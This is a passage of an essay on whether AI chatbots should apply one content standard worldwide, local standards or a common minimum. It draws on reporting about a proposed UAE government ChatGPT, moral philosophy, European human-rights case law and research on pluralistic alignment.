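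The one pilot that OpenAI described was less contentious. The company was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that followed the local curriculum and teaching methods.

### A version for the government of the United Arab Emirates

On the same day, the news site Semafor reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company chaired by the Emirati president's brother, on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. The chatbot was expected to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project told Semafor that the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

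That is a single anonymous account of what one side wanted, and it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. An investment firm backed by G42, OpenAI's partner, had also bought OpenAI shares the previous October.

If the account is right, the plan would be hard to reconcile with the rule on the balance of facts. But OpenAI made that commitment for products it offers directly to consumers, and it's unclear whether a version for government staff would count as one. The ban on large-scale manipulation would apply either way, though a chatbot could favour the monarchy in less obvious ways, such as by describing the monarchy's critics only briefly.

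The public in the UAE would keep using the global version of ChatGPT. Albergotti writes that OpenAI planned to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits content and to tell users when a restriction applied. For example, in a country that banned the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, someone who asked about gay rights might see a message saying that the request violated local law.

OpenAI and Abu Dhabi have since become closer partners. The partnership began early in the year, according to Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026). The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports that they signed a series of agreements on 2 November, after the emirate's crown prince met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The four agreements cover government services, energy, investment and education. Free Press Journal's *Abu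 Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) describes a related pilot in which AI helps check food import applications and officials make the final decisions.

OpenAI also lets business customers run GPT-5.2 on computers inside the UAE, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. The computers' location doesn't determine which content rules apply. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a release of the specialized government version, so outsiders can't yet test its answers about the monarchy.

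### From withheld posts to unwritten answers

Social media companies have dealt with conflicting national rules for much longer. In January 2012, Twitter announced that it could withhold a post in one country and leave it visible elsewhere. It first used this power that October, when German police asked it to block the account of a banned neo-Nazi group. People in Germany saw a notice in place of the posts, which people in other countries could still read. Google began publishing counts of government removal requests in 2010, and other large platforms later did the same.

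This system depends on the post existing. Its author can appeal, a journalist abroad can read it and judge whether the government overreached, and researchers can compare the number of requests from different countries. If a chatbot never writes an answer, there is no text to restore or examine. The user may not realize anything is missing, as with the unannounced restrictions the Oversight Board found.

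OpenAI's promised notices would help, but how well they work depends on how the company imposes the restriction. If a separate classifier blocks a finished draft, the system can record which rule the draft broke, notify the user and keep the draft for an appeal. The company can also count the blocked drafts. If the company instead trains the model to avoid a subject, there may be no draft to keep, and the model would have to detect its own omission before telling the user. Albergotti reports that OpenAI adapts its models to local markets through additional training.

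Counts of government requests would also be less informative for chatbots than for platforms. A request to a platform usually identifies particular posts or accounts. But a government could ask a chatbot company to add a single rule that changed millions of answers, and the company would report it as one request. A more useful report would include the wording of the rule and the number of answers it affected.

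A chatbot's behaviour is also less predictable than a platform's block. The same question can produce different answers. Users can also sometimes get around restrictions by rephrasing a request, so a regulator who tests a restriction once can't be sure it will work for the next user.

Applying rules by location causes problems for both kinds of service. Someone in Dubai can use a VPN to appear to be in London, and a Londoner visiting Dubai may find Emirati rules applied to an ordinary question. A chatbot company also has to decide what to do when a user asks a question in London and later opens the chat history in Dubai. It could hide the old answer or leave it there, but it would probably need a rule for this before it could promise to comply with local law.

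Language is a poor substitute for location. Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries, and German speakers in Switzerland aren't subject to German criminal law just because they speak German. A company that trained a restriction into a model's Arabic answers could apply one government's rules to people in Cairo or Detroit. Keeping the local version separate, or checking the user's country before applying a local policy, would reduce that risk.

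Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, partly because people will be able to run small, unrestricted models on their phones. But he also expects many people to use AI mainly for everyday work, and they may have little reason to look for an alternative to the official version.

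## Arguments for one standard, local standards or a common minimum

A company that can apply a different policy in each country still has to decide whether it should. A common argument for doing so conflates relativism, pluralism and toleration, which philosophers distinguish. The argument is that cultures disagree about insults to religion, so no culture's view is correct, so each culture should have its own rules.

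### What disagreement can and can't prove

In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), the philosopher Gilbert Harman distinguished several kinds of relativism and was inclined to accept them all. The one closest to the common argument is meta-ethical relativism, the view that two conflicting moral judgements about the same case can both be right. If a reader in Manila thinks it was wrong to publish the comment about the Catholic Church and a reader in Stockholm thinks it was fine, a meta-ethical relativist holds that neither has to be mistaken.

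Harman set strict conditions for such a case. The two people must be judging the same act, neither can be relying on a factual error or bad reasoning, and the case can't be borderline. Rating data seldom meet these conditions. For example, some of the South African raters who saw nothing hateful in the joke about Harlem may not have known what Harlem was.

Disagreement among raters, even well-informed ones, isn't enough to establish moral relativism. People in 16 countries also disagreed about whether claims about COVID-19 were true, but that doesn't imply the virus behaved differently for each of them. A relativist needs a further premise, for example that no evidence or reasoning could ever settle the moral dispute and that there is no moral truth beyond what reasoning could settle. Harman believed something like this. In Harman and Thomson's *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity* (1995),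 he compares moral disagreements to disagreements about what to pay for a house, which have no correct answer in advance except in relation to some framework. More survey data wouldn't settle whether he is right, because his argument is about the nature of morality.

Different rules in different places don't require relativism either. In Harman's example, drivers keep left in England and right in France, but both follow the same principle of driving on the side that law and custom prescribe. He says the same about politeness and etiquette. A developer who thinks everyone should avoid needlessly upsetting other people can therefore have a chatbot advise against giving a clock as a gift in Taipei and recommend one in Toronto. Much of what companies call localization is compatible with a single moral standard.

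### Why relativism doesn't require tolerance

Wong's *Moral relativism* (1998) separates meta-ethical relativism from normative relativism, the doctrine that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who live by a different morality. Bernard Williams explained in *Morality* (1972) why normative relativism doesn't follow from the meta-ethical view. The relativist claims that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", then concludes that it is wrong for any society to interfere with another. But the "wrong" in that conclusion is meant to apply to every society, which the initial claim rules out.

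According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026), most philosophers think it is a mistake to infer tolerance from relativism. If a society's morality requires it to convert its neighbours, a consistent relativist can object only from the standpoint of some other society. An AI company that became convinced of relativism would therefore have no more reason to defer to local rules than to export its own.

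Isaiah Berlin (1998), in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, held a different view, value pluralism: there are many real human values, they can conflict, and a person with enough imagination can understand why others pursue different ones. "I am not a relativist," he wrote, because he didn't think choosing between kindness and concentration camps was like choosing whether to take milk in coffee. Freedom to criticize a church and respect for what others hold sacred could both be real values in Berlin's sense, and any rule about the Church comment gives up some of one or the other.

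Pluralists can still say that people are wrong. Berlin thought the Nazis were mistaken about facts, for example in believing that some people are subhuman, and he thought others had to fight them. He held that toleration follows from pluralism but not from relativism. But toleration may not follow from pluralism, since a pluralist could accept that liberty and social harmony are both real values and put harmony first.

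AI researchers sometimes confuse pluralism with relativism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), for example, describes pluralism as recognizing that values are "culturally relative", which Berlin denied. The difference matters in practice because a relativist might treat a disagreement between raters as final, while a pluralist would ask what each side is trying to protect and whether either has its facts wrong.

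John Rawls defended toleration without settling whether relativism is true. He argued that reasonable people in a free society will always hold different beliefs about how to live. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applies this argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel argues that even if a developer had discovered the true moral theory, the developer couldn't persuade everyone of it by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. He concludes that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

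### The case for one standard

The human rights argument for a single standard can be set out in four steps:

1. Everyone has certain basic interests, such as being free from persecution and being able to criticize those in power.
2. Governments and majorities are often the ones who threaten these interests.
3. A protection that a government or majority can switch off is no protection against them.
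4. Therefore, an AI system should apply the same basic protections everywhere.

The third step matters most because someone who asks a chatbot for a flyer criticizing the king of Thailand most needs free speech where the law forbids the flyer. If the chatbot's protections for speech follow local law, they don't apply there.

The argument covers only rules that protect basic interests. It gives no reason to apply AILuminate's ban on erotic chat worldwide, for instance.

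Critics object that human rights are a Western product. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating a declaration of rights, the American Anthropological Association stated that values are relative to culture and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions, but much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote. In the 1990s, Lee Kuan Yew and other leaders argued that "Asian values" put order and family ahead of individual liberty.

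The economist Amartya Sen replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that Western thought isn't consistently liberal. Plato and Augustine both cared more about order than freedom, and the idea of equal rights for everyone is fairly new in the West too. Asian traditions also include strong defences of tolerance. In the third century BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka had inscriptions carved urging people to respect one another's sects. In the 1590s, the Mughal emperor Akbar was defending religious freedom while the Inquisition was still persecuting heretics in Europe. Sen argued that neither liberty nor authority is particular to one part of the world, though he didn't claim that either emperor had a modern theory of rights. He added that governments appealing to Asian values don't speak for the Asian dissidents they jail.

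The drafting history also supports Sen's view. Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among the Declaration's main drafters, and Hansa Mehta of India had "all men" changed to "all human beings" in its first article. Gabriel cites research that finds justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

Sen's reply works better for general rights than for detailed rules. Ashoka's inscriptions show that respect for other religions isn't a Western invention, but they could support either side on the Church comment. The United Nations and European human rights bodies also disagree about religious insults. Gabriel notes that human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it isn't obvious what they require of an AI system.

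### The case for local standards

The argument for local standards also has four steps:

1. People should help shape the rules they live under.
2. Whether something is insulting or indecent depends on local language, history and custom.
3. Outsiders usually know less about these things and don't live with the results.
4. Therefore, each community should shape the rules that AI systems apply to it.

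The first step concerns self-government and the second concerns knowledge, and a company can satisfy one without the other. It could hire an expert to explain the meme about New Year's Eve in Cologne without giving Germans any say over the rule. It could also let Germans choose a rule that outside experts consider unwise.

A company that asks for "local" rules often gets the government's rules or the majority's. The UAE version of ChatGPT that Semafor described would have reflected the wishes of officials in a country where most residents are foreign nationals and no one can vote the ruling family out. An Indian policy on religious insults could follow what most Hindus think and still apply to some 200 million Muslims. Neither rule would have the support that the first step requires.

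Defenders of local standards can answer that they never meant to endorse such rules. On their view, a local rule has authority only if the people it affects can take part in making it, object to it and keep basic protections even when the decision goes against them. This is a good answer, but it means every community must meet the same conditions, so a defensible case for local standards includes at least a few universal ones.

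Gabriel gives three reasons for looking beyond each society's own principles: some societies support oppressive practices, decent societies with different moral beliefs still come into conflict, and a developer may be unable to divide a global technology neatly into national versions. The first two reasons don't depend on the technology, but the third is weaker than it was in 2020 because developers can now give a classifier a different policy for each country, although classifiers still often misapply unfamiliar rules.

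### Rewriting a category with the people it covers

Local participants can also help before anyone chooses a rule, by changing how a taxonomy describes the harm. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, take the idea of vernacularization from Sally Engle Merry, a legal anthropologist who studied how communities adopt human rights. In vernacularization, a community adopts a set of concepts and reworks them to fit its own values and problems, whereas in translation, specialists keep the concepts fixed and find local equivalents for them.

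AfriGuard's native speakers mostly did the first kind of work, checking examples within categories the researchers had already chosen. The students in Ghana and India who described new problems with AI-generated images came closer to the second, though they didn't write the resulting categories.

Kennedy and Vargas Campos illustrate the method with schools rather than a country. They start from a general definition of misinformation as false, misleading or low-quality information that gives people false beliefs. Then they consider what is distinctive about education, where pupils need room to make mistakes, teachers have legitimate authority, people learn from one another, and the purpose is to change the learner. The category becomes "accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms", which covers material that looks correct but is wrong and material that reflects reasoning experts have rejected.

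The rewritten category reveals different consequences. A wrong explanation can lower a pupil's marks, strain the pupil's relationship with a teacher and, over time, weaken trust in schools. Teachers may get the blame for an AI system's mistakes. The new definition could also change what a classifier flags. A maths solution that reaches the right answer by an invalid method might pass a filter for false statements but would violate the education version.

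Kennedy and Vargas Campos's example illustrates the process but doesn't test it. They built it from research on education and don't report having teachers or pupils rewrite the category, although they say communities should drive the process. They acknowledge that involving communities takes time and money, and that groups whom earlier researchers treated badly may refuse to take part. Participation also doesn't settle who speaks for a community. Parents might welcome software that reports a pupil's mistakes, while the pupil would see it as spying.

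### The case for a common minimum

A common minimum is a small set of prohibitions that apply everywhere, with other rules left to vary. Its supporters can argue as follows:

1. Reasonable people will continue to disagree about religion and morality.
2. They can still agree on some rules for a particular subject, each for their own reasons.
3. A rule that people accept for their own reasons doesn't impose anyone else's beliefs on them.
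4. Therefore, AI systems should apply those rules everywhere and let the others differ.

One person may oppose violence because human life is sacred, another because citizens have a contract with the state, and a third because violence causes suffering. All three can agree that a chatbot shouldn't help plan a massacre without settling which reason is best. Rawls called this kind of agreement an "overlapping consensus", and Gabriel suggests human rights as a candidate for such a consensus on AI.

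Deciding how much the minimum should contain is harder. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls gave a short list of rights that every society must respect, including rights to life, to freedom from slavery and to some liberty of conscience. He counted Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration as human rights proper, subject to interpretation. This leaves out freedom of expression, which is Article 19. A developer who followed Rawls closely might therefore leave the flyer against the Thai king to local law, which defenders of one standard would consider a serious failure.

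According to Gabriel, the underlying trade-off is that rights not to be harmed have wide support but give little guidance beyond ruling some actions out. Rights to goods and services would give developers more guidance on what AI should do, but fewer people accept them.

Agreement on words may also hide disagreement about what they mean. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including fairness, privacy and avoiding harm. The documents differed over what the principles meant and how to apply them, and Gabriel asks whether the terms are only "placeholders". Companies and other private organizations wrote the largest share of the documents, while Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were poorly represented. Gabriel concludes that it might be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI.

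Later work supports his doubt about wording. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of preference-labelling data. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the raters who resolve such conflicts to judges, but finds that the raters have far too much discretion and too little scrutiny. Nearly everyone could accept both "no hatred of religious groups" and "freedom to criticize institutions" and still disagree about the Church comment.

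*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more fundamental objection, based on Isaiah Berlin's work. If some values can't be ranked, then applying written principles to a case requires a ranking that doesn't exist. The system has to weigh the values implicitly, choose between them arbitrarily or ask a person every time.

Supporters of a minimum can reply that courts face the same problem and still decide cases. A judge can allow the Church comment, explain why, and admit that believers have lost something, without claiming to measure free speech and respect on a common scale. Berlin denied that every conflict can be resolved without loss, but he didn't deny that people can make reasonable choices. This implies that developers should agree on decided examples as well as principles, and publish their reasons, so that people can see where the agreement ends.

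### How a European court combines common and local rules

The European Court of Human Rights has worked with a common minimum for decades. It hears complaints against 46 countries, all bound by the same convention, but gives national authorities some room, known as the margin of appreciation, to decide how to apply certain rights.

The leading case concerned *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren that included advice about sex. An English court convicted its British publisher, Richard Handyside, of obscenity, although the book circulated freely in much of Europe. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court found no violation of free expression. It saw no uniform European idea of morals and thought national authorities were better placed to judge what their society required. But it held that free expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb",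 and that the Court would have the final say.

Five years later, in *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), the Court used that power to rule against the British government over a Northern Ireland law that made sex between men a crime. The government had pointed to strong local opposition to changing the law. The Court ruled against it because the law intruded on a very private part of life and most member countries no longer thought such a law necessary.

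The size of the margin depends on the subject. Governments have no margin on torture, little on restricting political speech, and more on morals and religion. An AI company could copy this structure by applying a few prohibitions everywhere, protecting political criticism almost everywhere, and letting rules on nudity or blasphemy vary more. Local policymakers would have to give reasons for their rules, and someone independent would review the rules.

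The model can favor local majorities over minorities, a weakness that matters for hate and religious insults. In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), the Court let Austria seize a satirical film that mocked Christian beliefs, partly because most people in Tyrol were Catholic. The ruling favored that majority over Tyroleans who wanted to see the film. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in 1999 that courts shouldn't grant a margin of appreciation in conflicts between majorities and minorities, because minorities depend on outside protection. The UN Human Rights Committee goes further and rejects it altogether for freedom of expression.

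The model also depends on independent review by the Court. Handyside and Dudgeon could take their governments to judges whom those governments didn't control and who had to publish their reasoning. Most chatbot users who are denied an answer because of a local rule have no similar body to appeal to. If a company copied the margin without the independent review, it would mostly be giving governments more freedom.

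### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Researchers have also tried to make AI systems themselves accommodate different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a system can do this. The table applies each one to the Church comment, which 38% of raters called harmful.

| Form | Definition | If a user asks whether the comment is hateful | If a classifier has to allow or block it |
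|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | The system gives every reasonable answer to a question | It explains why some readers say yes and others no | It returns both "allow" and "block" |
| Steerable | The system faithfully reflects a perspective that someone has chosen | It answers as, say, a defender of free speech would | It applies the chosen policy |
| Distributional | The system gives each answer as often as a given population does | It says "yes" about 38% of the time | It blocks the comment about 38% of the time |

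Overton pluralism takes its name from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. It suits a chatbot that discusses a disputed question, or a tool that shows human moderators the arguments on each side. A classifier can't use it to reach a verdict, because it can't both allow and block the same content. Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive evidence behind it or support from a large part of the population, but they warn that a badly drawn window could create false balance between strong and weak views.

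Distributional pluralism lets a classifier reach a verdict, but its verdicts on the same comment can vary. If it made a new random choice each time, someone who posted the Church comment three times would get it through at least once about 95% of the time (1 − 0.38³). Two people who wrote the same words could also be treated differently for no reason. Sorensen and colleagues say such randomness is unsuitable where a system's behaviour needs tight control. They designed this form of pluralism mainly for uses such as simulating survey answers, and they acknowledge that it is unclear which population a general chatbot should match.

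There is a moral argument for some randomness. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on algorithmic decisions, draws on John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to one job, a lottery gives each an equal chance. That reasoning is less convincing for the Church comment. Its author and offended Catholics have competing claims, but the share of raters who object doesn't measure how strong their claim is. A coin toss also gives the losing side no reason it could challenge.

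A company could instead predict the 38% and block anything above a fixed threshold. The verdict would then be consistent, but the system would no longer be distributionally pluralistic, and the company would again have to choose a decision rule.

Steerable pluralism therefore fits an allow-or-block classifier best, and Sorensen and colleagues mention hate speech detection as one of its uses. A policy-conditioned classifier is steerable in this sense if it follows the policy it is given. An operator who tells it to judge "as a Catholic would" risks getting a stereotype, since Catholics disagree with one another about the Church. A written rule with examples is easier to check. The operator still has to decide which perspectives to allow, because a system that could adopt any perspective could adopt that of someone who wants to spread hatred.

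Newer methods don't remove that choice. *VISPA* (2026) selects values that seem relevant to a question and adjusts the model's internal activity to express them, without extra training. It improved results on all three forms for health and general questions. Those tests measure how well a model expresses different values, but a moderator still has to decide which values should prevail.

### Who chose the kind of pluralism?

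Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, objects that developers who adopt pluralism already make contested choices. First-order choices include what counts as a value, whose values to collect, how to measure them and how to resolve conflicts. Second-order choices concern who has the authority to make the first-order ones, and by what process. In a talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), she says projects often pick among the first-order options almost at random, without explaining why one is more legitimate than another.

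Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to diversity hides a single set of values. For example, a classifier might offer a strict and a loose setting for each country. If the same company wrote both settings using the same definition of hate, local users could choose how sensitive the classifier is but would have no say in how hate is defined. She proposes that developers publish "value cards" that record their choices at both levels. A card would help outsiders see whom a developer consulted, though it wouldn't give the developer authority it didn't already have.

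She also argues that treating pluralism as a universal good contradicts pluralist principles. Berlin would probably have disagreed. He thought pluralism was a true account of human values, and someone can believe it is true everywhere without believing that one way of life is best.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that aligning AI with users' intentions, or with the goal of being helpful, honest and harmless, leaves too many questions open and gives other affected people no adequate justification. They want AI to follow principles that come from a fair process. A company that only matches preferences can tell a Catholic who objects to the Church comment only that 62% of raters disagreed. If the company had used a fair process, it could also explain how Catholics took part and which arguments decided the matter.

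Fairness doesn't guarantee a good decision, and some people would rather leave the choice to experts. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Baum and Steingrüber, 2025) contrasts that option with letting affected people decide. For rules about insults, the two options are hard to separate, because the people a remark targets may be the best experts on what it means.

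People can also disagree about how to design the process, which risks an infinite regress. Gabriel admitted in 2020 that voting on principles could lead back to the paradoxes of social choice, which can make a majority contradict itself. But people can compare imperfect processes without finding a perfect one. Gabriel suggested that a good process should give no party an arbitrary advantage, produce detailed guidance, remain stable, leave few gaps and include everyone willing to cooperate.

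The two public consultations on chatbot rules meet some of these conditions, but Anthropic's included only Americans and OpenAI's included only people who could read English. A Catholic in Manila who speaks only Tagalog would have little reason to accept the result of either.

Gabriel's last condition is that the process must be able to correct widespread moral mistakes, because people today may be making errors as serious as those of earlier generations. A company that fixed its rules by holding a single vote in Northern Ireland in 1981 might have written the law that Jeffrey Dudgeon challenged into its software.
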